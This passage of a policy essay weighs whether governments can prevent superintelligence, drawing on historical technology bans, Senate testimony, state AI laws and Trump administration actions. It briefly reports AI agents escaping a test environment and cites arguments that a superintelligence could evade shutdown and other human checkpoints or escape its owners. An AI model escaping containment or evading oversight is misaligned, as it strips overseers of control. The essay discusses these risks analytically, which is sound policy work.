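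AI Impacts attributes much of this restraint to social norms, particularly when enforceable regulation supports them. A company that infected volunteers without permission would lose its reputation as well as its licence. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for rejecting something good. Restricting a technology's use can also slow its development, as happened with nuclear power after about 1970, because builders usually learn to make things more cheaply by making more of them.

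The obvious objection is that nobody has given up a technology nearly as valuable as superintelligence would be. Geoengineering might be worth trillions, but the benefit would be spread across the whole planet, and no company could charge for it. Vaccine makers would not have earned much more by selling the same doses a month earlier. AI Impacts itself considers this its biggest reason for doubt, and expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. The objection is stronger where military advantage is at stake, since a government might forgo cheap electricity more readily than a weapon it expected its rival to build. Some states did abandon nuclear weapons programmes, which partly answers the objection, but most of them had a powerful ally or were under heavy pressure from one.

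Norms can also break down quickly. Geoengineering was close to taboo among climate scientists until the editor of a leading climate journal challenged the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold. AI Impacts is unsure that a taboo could even begin in AI, where so many people have already built careers.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why societies so often respond late. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In his example, people in 1908 could still have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Technology Liberation Front,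 a blog critical of technology regulation, quotes his statement that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). The blog describes the dilemma as the difficulty of putting genies back in their bottles.

Taken to its extreme, the dilemma implies that control is always either premature or too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests this against four decades of experience and finds it clearly refuted. Regulators caught up with many kinds of pollution because even new machines release familiar substances. Nuclear power and aviation became safe because a limited number of competent organisations ran them and built in layers of precaution. Control worked less well for technologies that were hard to define, among which the article includes AI, cloning and nanotechnology. Superintelligence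 would probably come from a few large facilities, which would help regulators, but it is hard to define because nobody can say exactly where it begins.

Existing AI models are at the second stage of Collingridge's dilemma, since hundreds of millions of people use them and a large industry opposes limits on them. Superintelligence is still at the first stage, when a government can change course more easily but has to act on a forecast. People could reform the car industry at the second stage, after the harm appeared, but they might not get that chance with a superintelligence that had escaped their control.

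Hanson uses the first half of the dilemma to argue against prevention. He says people mostly learn to control things by observing examples and trying to control them, so a ban on powerful AI would make it hard to learn how to control it. Supporters of a ban can answer that researchers could still study existing models, though these may behave differently from superintelligence. Technology Liberation Front objects that people who call for early control rarely supply a detailed blueprint. This was a fair criticism in 2018, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is detailed enough for critics to dispute its numbers.

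*Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends that when the stakes are high and little is known, governments impose more control than they may turn out to need and keep the power to loosen it as they learn. The article acknowledges that this would shift authority from elected bodies to technical agencies.

### Delay and permanent prevention

The six cases show that restraint sometimes works, but not that it usually does. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, and far fewer states have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared. But restraint was weakest where the gains were large. The Soviet Union built a bomb despite the Baruch Plan, and the encryption controls collapsed about nine years after PGP appeared. Reproductive cloning is the only case in which a prohibition has apparently stopped anyone from making the first example, and it also has the least to offer.

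The choice of cases affects this result. Early in the 19th century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. More cases like that would favour the futility argument. Cases that would weaken it are harder to find, because a technology that people quietly decided not to develop leaves few records.

Past cases offer better evidence that restraints can delay a technology than that they can prevent it permanently. The recombinant DNA moratorium was a deliberate delay, the encryption controls turned out to be one, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century without ending it. The restraints on cloning and genome editing may prove permanent, but they are too recent for anyone to know. The value of a delay depends on how people use it, and the biologists of 1974 used theirs to write safety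 rules.

Most of these restraints counted as successes even though they were incomplete. Nine states have nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union ran a secret germ weapons programme and three gene-edited children have been born, but none of this has caused a global catastrophe so far. AI Impacts warns that if a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, matching the success of nuclear regulation would not be good enough. But none of the six technologies combined gains as large as those expected from superintelligence with a serious chance of destroying the first user, so the six cases cannot show how governments would behave if they believed superintelligence carried both.

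## How beliefs about superintelligence change the argument

People who agree that governments cannot or should not ban superintelligence often disagree about what to expect from it. Some think nobody will ever build it, while others expect it within a few years and fear that it could kill everyone. They cannot all be right, so the number of people who reject a ban is weak evidence for any one of their arguments.

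### Opponents of a ban who do not fear superintelligence

In June 2026 the magazine Persuasion published Miotti's case for a worldwide ban, and in July it ran a reply, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. The reply's subtitle, that you can't ban something that doesn't exist, is false if taken literally, since countries banned human reproductive cloning before anyone had done it. A sceptic might go further and hold that superintelligence will never be built. On that view a ban would be unnecessary, but the sceptic could hardly argue that it would fail to prevent superintelligence. The sceptic would have to object to its side effects, such as the loss of useful models that exceeded a compute threshold.

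In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The usual picture puts animals, humans and future machines on a single scale of intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools. AI is one of those tools, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who use it.

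They expect to find few tasks like chess, where a person can add almost nothing to what the machine does. As a test, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments in which an AI persuades someone to give a small bonus to charity would be weak evidence against the prediction about persuasion, because people often give to charity anyway.

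Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people can keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power by auditing them, monitoring them and limiting what they can access.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against drastic measures mainly on the grounds that AI will change society slowly. Researchers may improve AI methods quickly, but companies still have to build products from them, and people have to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but by one estimate it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI follows the same course, governments will have decades to adapt. The paper also argues that restricting powerful AI to a few companies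 would reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same flawed models, and that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

They also argue that nonproliferation, by which they mean any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, is infeasible to enforce because the methods are widely known and costs keep falling. These reasons are close to premises 1 and 2. But the same writers concede that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence if one were coming. Their case against a ban therefore depends on both their forecast and the difficulty of enforcement.

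Slow adoption does not protect against a system that can do harm without anyone adopting it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change. AI agents that escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, do not have to wait either. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human.

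The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen opposes restrictions because he expects AI to do enormous good. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) argues that people own and control AI as they do any other technology. He said in an interview that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). His firm, a16z, summarises the essay as a warning that the considerable threat is "not aggressively pursuing global AI dominance". He also wants the free market to decide AI's future, according to the description of Andreessen and Casado's podcast *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023).

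On this view, stopping AI would be wrong as well as hopeless. According to Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), a summary of the essay's arguments, nobody can contain AI like plutonium because it is "math and code", and trying would take totalitarian oppression. If oppression could stop AI, however, then stopping it would be terrible but possible. The contrast with plutonium also works better for published methods and copied weights than for large training runs, which need chips that governments can count. The essay assumes that people would stay in control, so it offers little reassurance to anyone who fears that a superintelligence would escape its owners.

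### Opposite conclusions from the same danger

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes AI as a threat to humanity through dangers such as loss of control, bioterrorism and tyranny. Yet he calls the idea of stopping it, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is very simple, since the technology almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. If one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He does not see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop without a real means of enforcement.

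He allows one exception, which is that democracies could deny authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, then "spend" the extra time on building AI more carefully. He writes in a footnote that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". That weakens his claim about enforcement, because if a few countries can keep China from getting the chips it needs to catch up, they also have some means of enforcing an agreement, at least while advanced chips remain scarce.

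By September Amodei was calling for American companies to slow down. He could say that this was only the "slight moderation" he had thought possible in January, but a reader of the January essay would not have expected him to propose legally required waits of 60 to 90 days that same year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, rate the danger much higher than Amodei does, but they think governments can still prevent it. They set out their view in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI wants the world to have an "off switch", the ability to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere.

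Miotti's article in Persuasion takes a similar position. He compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons because both depend on a large industrial process that outsiders can trace. As evidence, he cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025. Under his agreement, member countries would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any outsider who tried to build superintelligence. He argues that no country has an interest in anyone developing a technology that could overpower every government's security forces, including its own. He may be right, but a government that agreed with Andreessen would expect to control the technology and would therefore want it first. In September Miotti repeated his call in Time. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent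 AI While We Still Can* (2026), also by Miotti, urges governments in its standfirst to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

Some people who think superintelligence can be prevented are not alarmed by it. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2019 that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer was simple: "don't build one." *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats his remark as one version of a wider argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can still avert disaster, whether by declining to build superintelligence, denying it weapons, keeping it dependent on human labour or switching it off.

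Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unpromising because a superintelligence would plan and persuade better than people and could probably get round any such checkpoint. The remaining option is to decide not to build one. Pinker gives the same advice as Miotti, but he presents it as a reason for calm, as if one person were making the decision. Premise 3, however, is about what happens when many people each decide separately.

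The evidence that would weaken one of these positions often leaves the others untouched, or even supports them:

| Belief about superintelligence | Who holds it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| It is not coming | Sceptics who see nothing to ban | AI that outperforms people with good tools at most cognitive work |
| AI will change society slowly | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI that clearly beats trained teams at forecasting, or talks people into harming themselves |
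| It is coming and good | Andreessen | Repeated failures by owners to control their systems |
| It is coming, dangerous and unstoppable | Amodei, in January 2026 | A reliable way to check that China had stopped |
| It is coming, dangerous and preventable | Yudkowsky and Soares, Miotti | Dangerous training runs on hardware too small to find |

### Short and long timelines

Forecasts of AI progress made or repeated in 2026 differ widely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that, if the exponential trend continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei says this may be only one or two years away. In November, Zvi's naive extrapolation from METR's findings put recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Narayanan, by contrast, says in the slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology* that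 AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. He and Kapoor repeated in their 2026 follow-up that rapid and widespread job losses were unlikely.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem. Amodei predicts what AI will be able to do, while Narayanan predicts when it will transform society. Amodei also expects many of the effects to come a few years after the capabilities. The important date for prevention is when someone could first build a superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for that because they reject the concept.

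If superintelligence is two years away, there is little time for a treaty. START I took nine years to negotiate, and Scher and colleagues expected robust security features in chips to take two to five years to develop. But a short timeline also means only a handful of companies could build the first superintelligence, in data centres too large to hide. Governments could order those companies to stop much sooner than they could set up a system to monitor thousands of small groups.

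A long timeline would give governments decades to test inspections and learn to trust each other, but the compute needed for a given capability would fall in the meantime. Even at threefold a year, the lowest of the main estimates, it would fall 59,000-fold in ten years and about 3.5 billion-fold in twenty. The trend may not last that long, but if it did, any limit based on today's hardware would be useless long before the twenty years were up.

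How much this matters depends on why superintelligence is far away. It may need vastly more compute than anyone has now, in which case only the biggest spenders could afford it at first. Or it may need an idea that nobody has had yet. By the time somebody had the idea, compute would be cheap and plentiful, and many groups might be able to use the idea at once. A regulator would find that much harder to deal with, and might have no warning.

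Miotti expects the cost of building advanced AI to fall, as do Kapoor and Narayanan, but they draw opposite conclusions. Miotti warns in Persuasion that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor, and that terrorists might eventually be able to build it. He therefore wants a ban now. Kapoor and Narayanan respond to proposals for restricting AI by arguing that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so any nonproliferation regime "would face constant erosion". They think such a regime would gain a few months at most, and that a single breakthrough making training cheaper could cause it to collapse. They would rather make society more resilient.

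Part of this disagreement comes from different aims. The gap of a few months is between the most capable models and those that anyone can use, which matters to someone worried about the misuse of AI that companies have already built. A ban on superintelligence would hold back the leading developers, so followers would have no new model to match. Advanced chips are also a physical bottleneck for large training runs at present. But the objection will get stronger as costs fall, as Miotti assumes when arguing for urgency.

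Someone who calls prevention futile can argue that superintelligence will come too soon for a treaty and that building it will soon take too little compute to control. Both claims are true only if small groups follow closely behind the leaders. On the earlier figures for Grok 4, a group with 16 data-centre chips would be two to seven years behind, depending on how fast the compute requirement falls. If the ability to build superintelligence spread at the slower rate, an emergency ban would have to cover only fairly large facilities for several years, giving governments time to negotiate a more durable agreement.

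### When the expectation makes itself true

An eclipse will happen on the predicted day even if nobody expects it, but some forecasts come true because people believe them. The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because a rumour of its failure makes customers withdraw their money.

Premise 3 can work like that rumour. In the assurance game described earlier, each side should stop if it puts the chance that the other will stop above one in three. If the American and Chinese governments each put it at one in two, both stop. If officials in each country then spend a year insisting that the other side will never stop, and the estimates fall to one in five, both build, even though the technology, the danger and what each country wants have not changed. Each government can then point to the other's programme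 as proof that its pessimism was justified. Predictions that the other country would not stop, like those of Sacks and Ma Jihua, may help to make themselves true.

If both governments think superintelligence is fairly safe, premise 3 is more like an eclipse forecast, because trust between them would not change the result. The other premises depend on belief to different degrees. Copies of open-weight models will stay in circulation whatever anyone thinks about recalling them. Falling costs depend on belief a little, because companies pay for research that they expect to be useful. Premise 4 depends on it more, because a government that considers verification impossible has no reason to fund it. Most of the technical methods that Baker and colleagues described still need development, so without funding they will not be ready, and the government will seem to have been right.

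Money already spent can have a similar effect. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. They argued that such talk locks countries in, because investors then want returns and governments have promises to keep.

A self-fulfilling belief can still be correct. A bank customer is right to withdraw his money if everyone else is doing so, and a government that stops on trust while its rival builds gets its worst outcome. But deposit insurance gives bank customers a reason to stay calm, and inspections or public commitments might do something similar for governments. No such measure would help if the forecast held whatever people believed.

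Warnings of catastrophe might also encourage a race to build AI, because they may make it seem powerful enough to be worth having first. A 2023 editorial in Nature argued that talk of AI doom encourages nations to compete. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk had increased investment in AI, and thought that ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation for the boom. One of them, Risto Uuk, is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

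### Is MIRI's warning deterministic?

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and society can do little but adapt. Amodei came close to this view in January when he wrote that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable" from the moment humanity invented the transistor. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly reject determinism, but they too write that dangerous capabilities will "inevitably become widely available".

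Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for determinism in one text from each of three camps. They chose MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) to represent people who fear extinction, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) for those who want faster progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2022), for critics who focus on the harm AI already does. They asked how each text described the future, whose interests and values it favoured, what role it gave science, and whether it allowed that people could change AI's course.

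They found determinism in the views of Andreessen, DAIR and MIRI. They argue that Andreessen rejects determinism in theory but treats free markets and new technology as the only way to prosperity, so that regulation can only get in the way. DAIR insists that people may refuse to build harmful systems, yet expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist. They call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic" because it presents human disempowerment or extinction as virtually certain unless governments act at once. They acknowledge that MIRI still sees a narrow window for action.

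The charge of fatalism confuses two beliefs, one about whether superintelligence will arrive and another about what will happen if it does. Amodei's remark about the transistor is about whether it will arrive, and he thinks the outcome depends on humanity's character and determination. MIRI holds nearly the opposite view, that people can choose whether to build superintelligence but will have little say in what follows. Only the belief that superintelligence is inevitable supports the futility argument, and MIRI rejects that belief. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins with "If" because its prediction is conditional on someone building superintelligence, and MIRI's researchers have drafted a treaty to prevent that, which suggests they think it is avoidable.

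The charge has more force when applied to the outcome. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote MIRI as saying that a misaligned superintelligence "will be able to destroy us" and would be motivated to do so. Many people, including Narayanan and Kapoor, dispute how likely that is. MIRI's text also presents the off switch as the only workable remedy, which leaves little room for intermediate options such as the slower development that Amodei wants. MIRI's researchers have been less absolute elsewhere, since Scher and colleagues see some value even in a five-year halt.

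A single manifesto is also weak evidence about a whole camp, because people write manifestos to persuade. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their findings a snapshot and do not trace how these ideas reach policymakers. They apply the label "determinism" so broadly that few plans would avoid it. They find determinism in the European Union's AI Act, which assumes regulators can identify risks in advance, and in a 2023 American executive order, whose threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP assumes more compute means more danger. If all of these are deterministic, the label does not distinguish MIRI from most people who plan for AI.

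They propose instead that governments take a pragmatic approach and judge AI policies by observable results, not speculative scenarios. That is sensible for systems whose failures people can survive and correct. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that if superintelligence threatens humanity's existence, humanity will probably get only one chance to respond correctly, and the observable results would come too late.

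## Who uses the argument in politics, and to what effect

Oldenburg and Papyshev did not answer how beliefs about AI's inevitability reach policymakers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) addresses this question by examining six hearings on AI that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024.

### What senators heard

Rachel Leach sorted the witnesses by employer and grouped passages from 15 hours of recorded testimony by theme. She found that industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies were serving the nation's values by building it. Senators repeated these beliefs. She argues that the belief in inevitability shaped how senators saw their own job, because it made limits on AI look impossible as well as undesirable.

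Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, put that belief most directly in September 2023, when he told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can read the algorithms and send the software anywhere (Dally, 2023, *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*). He added that no country or company controls a "chokepoint" in AI development. According to PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*, he also told the hearing that a model fits on a USB drive and that developers can train one at a data centre anywhere in the world.

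Leach quotes the genie line but omits the conclusion Dally used it to support, that rules for AI would not be effective unless every major power took part. Dally urged the United States to negotiate with other governments, and he wanted licences for AI services in high-risk fields such as medicine and banking. He dismissed uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as "science fiction", so he would have seen little for a ban on superintelligence to prevent.

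Dally's claim about chokepoints was doubtful even then. Seven weeks earlier, Amodei had told the same subcommittee that AI production has bottlenecks, from chipmaking equipment to the chips themselves, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and the delays Chinese developers reported in 2026 suggest that restricting access to chips has an effect. Dally was speaking for a company that loses sales under such restrictions.

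Senator Cory Booker had used the same image in May 2023 as a reason to regulate AI. "There's no way to put this genie in the bottle," he said, adding that nobody could stop AI from moving forward. He was asking how Congress should set up an agency to regulate AI, according to the transcript (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Earlier in his remarks, he had compared AI to the car, which several federal agencies oversee, and called it unacceptable for Congress to do nothing.

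Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist Booker was questioning, replied that "there are more genies yet to come, from more bottles". His example was a machine that could improve itself, which nobody had built. Marcus had identified the gap in premise 1, but Booker moved on to corporate concentration.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, gave a political version of the argument in July 2023. He said of experts' calls to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. He was predicting what people would choose to do. The lack of rules is an odd reason for a legislator to give up, since Congress can write them, and Blumenthal still supported regulation. In the same hearing he called for "a cop on the AI beat" and discussed a national body that would license AI systems.

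### How far Leach's evidence goes

Leach writes that neither Blumenthal nor Sam Altman of OpenAI was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI development or limit the companies' power. The transcripts do not support this. Altman told the first hearing that he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capability, with the power to revoke the licence. Leach's account of his reasons for releasing products early is better supported. Altman contrasted gradual release with building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once", and never mentioned the option of not building such a system.

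She also has trouble showing that the senators got their beliefs from the industry. Booker spoke of the genie four months before Dally did. Other industry figures may have influenced Booker earlier, but the hearings cannot show this, because he and Dally may both have picked up a stock phrase from the news.

The study has other limits. Leach, its only author, is openly critical of the industry, and she gives examples of each belief without counting how often it came up. Her witness figures are inconsistent. The abstract says the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and the text says ten of 16 did, but the appendix lists 21 people. She classifies 11 of those 21 as having industry ties at the time, including Marcus and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who were both mainly academics. Bengio had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He told senators, without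 explaining the calculation, that the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, though never to zero. A study of inevitability tends to leave out this kind of testimony.

Leach sees a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Witnesses described AI as inevitable, but also suggested that it was so fragile that anything more than light regulation would stunt it. Christina Montgomery of IBM, for instance, wanted "precision regulation" of particular uses so that Congress would not hinder innovation. Leach attributes both claims to the industry as a whole, but mostly quotes different people for each. Someone could hold both without contradiction by saying that AI can't be stopped worldwide but could easily be driven out of America. The argument would then be about rivals, as it nearly always was in the legislative fights that followed.

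### The campaign against state laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so the states have written most of the American rules. The main federal response has been to seek pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

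By November 2025 some Republican lawmakers were again trying to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Trump supported them, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warning that China could otherwise "easily catch" the United States (quoted in *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*, IBTimes UK, 2025). *Trump, AI, and States' Rights* (The American Conservative, 2025) lists Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson and Marjorie Taylor Greene among the Republicans who opposed him.

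Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's main attempts to override the states was a statute. They were the order, a legislative framework published in March 2026 and a policy statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July.

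Pressure from Washington worked better on individual bills. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, proposed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and allowed whistleblowers to sue. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee had backed the bill unanimously, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican primary voters don't seem to have held the bill against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator by more than two to one in June. In Colorado, the legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI law with a weaker one while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over the original.

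Other states went ahead with AI laws. In August 2025, Illinois barred the use of AI to provide therapy. California enacted a law that September requiring the largest developers to report serious safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked the governor to veto it. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills.

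None of these four laws prohibits superintelligence. A company in California could lawfully build it if it published its safety framework and reported what went wrong. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote is therefore evidence that politicians want to let states regulate AI, but little evidence of whether they support preventing superintelligence. Fiefia himself told a panel in December 2026 that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave issues such as deepfakes and children's safety to the states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

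The people who wanted to pre-empt these laws complained that the laws would have too much effect, and seldom called them futile. CCIA's chief economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, almost all of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure depends on the association's own assumptions. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a more modest case at the December panel, saying that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do so. Complying with 50 sets of rules can be a real difficulty for a company whether or not regulation can prevent superintelligence.

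Congress has moved towards a compromise. In June 2026 a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have overridden certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the override. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said that three years is "a lifetime in AI". In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would leave stronger state laws in place.

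### Trump's statements and the White House accord

Trump has been willing to let the government review new models, but not to let it hold them back. In May 2026 he postponed signing an order on the most advanced systems because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft had proposed a review of up to 90 days before release. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days and makes participation voluntary. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who attributes the delay in signing to pushback from the industry and from David Sacks. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies were still asking the White House to publish the framework for these reviews (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

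Trump rejected Amodei's 12 September call for a slower pace. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026)). He also called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

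Only the remark about winning resembles a premise of the futility argument. Calling the danger a hoax implies that nobody needs to prevent it, and claiming tremendous power over the companies implies that the government could restrain them if it wished. When Trump promised on 19 September that "We will not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, he was describing a choice not to restrain it.

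Ten days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". Like the promises Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen in November, the accord deals with how people control AI systems and does not limit how capable those systems may become, so it does not require companies to stop short of superintelligence.

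Critics could accept the risk from China and still object. Subimal Bhattacharjee, an Indian policy adviser writing in the Hindustan Times, accepted that rules could slow American firms and help Chinese ones, and concluded that the rules should therefore cover China too. He also argued that voluntary promises would not hold when AI moves at machine speed. Dally had reached a similar conclusion about international rules three years earlier, from the premise that the spread of AI could not be reversed.

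### Election money

The companies and investors with a stake in these laws have also spent heavily on elections. The best-known group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen's firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the group was starting with more than $100 million, and the group said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a single national framework instead of differing state laws, and its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

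The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic announced that month that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes pre-emption unless Congress sets a strong standard of its own. Leading the Future had raised about six times as much as Anthropic gave, though Public First Action also has other donors. These figures predate most of the 2026 campaign.

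The two sides spending this money were not divided by whether they supported a ban on superintelligence. Public First Action asks for transparency and safeguards, and its largest known donor is building frontier models. Groups that want a ban, such as ControlAI, have had far less to spend on American elections. A candidate could take money from either side without having to say whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence.

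The effect of the spending is hard to judge. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The poll question combined two issues, and someone worried about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about superintelligence. Incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a proposed select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

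### Whose interests the argument serves

Critics of the industry, including Leach's study, say that the futility argument benefits those who profit from continued AI development. If nobody can stop superintelligence, a company bears less blame for building it and a legislator has less reason to interfere. The interests of those who make the argument give this criticism some support, since Nvidia sells the chips, Andreessen invests in AI companies, and Altman has a product to defend.

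Opponents of regulation similarly accuse its supporters of self-interest. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Sacks said it smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to hold back newer rivals. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging the government to regulate them felt "a little bit like a Trojan horse". Altman's testimony in 2023 lends some support to this suspicion. He told Booker that only a small number of companies would be able to make the most advanced models, and that this had dangers but also the benefit of leaving regulators fewer companies to watch. A licensing scheme based on that idea would favour companies that already had licences.

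Recent bills, however, would mostly cost the leading companies money and spare smaller challengers. The FRONTIER Act would exempt developers below 10²⁶ FLOP, and the Utah bill reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year. A ban on more capable models would hurt the leaders even more, because everyone else could catch up. Established companies would gain more from rules that are expensive to comply with but still let them advance, and from the tighter controls on distillation that Amodei wants.

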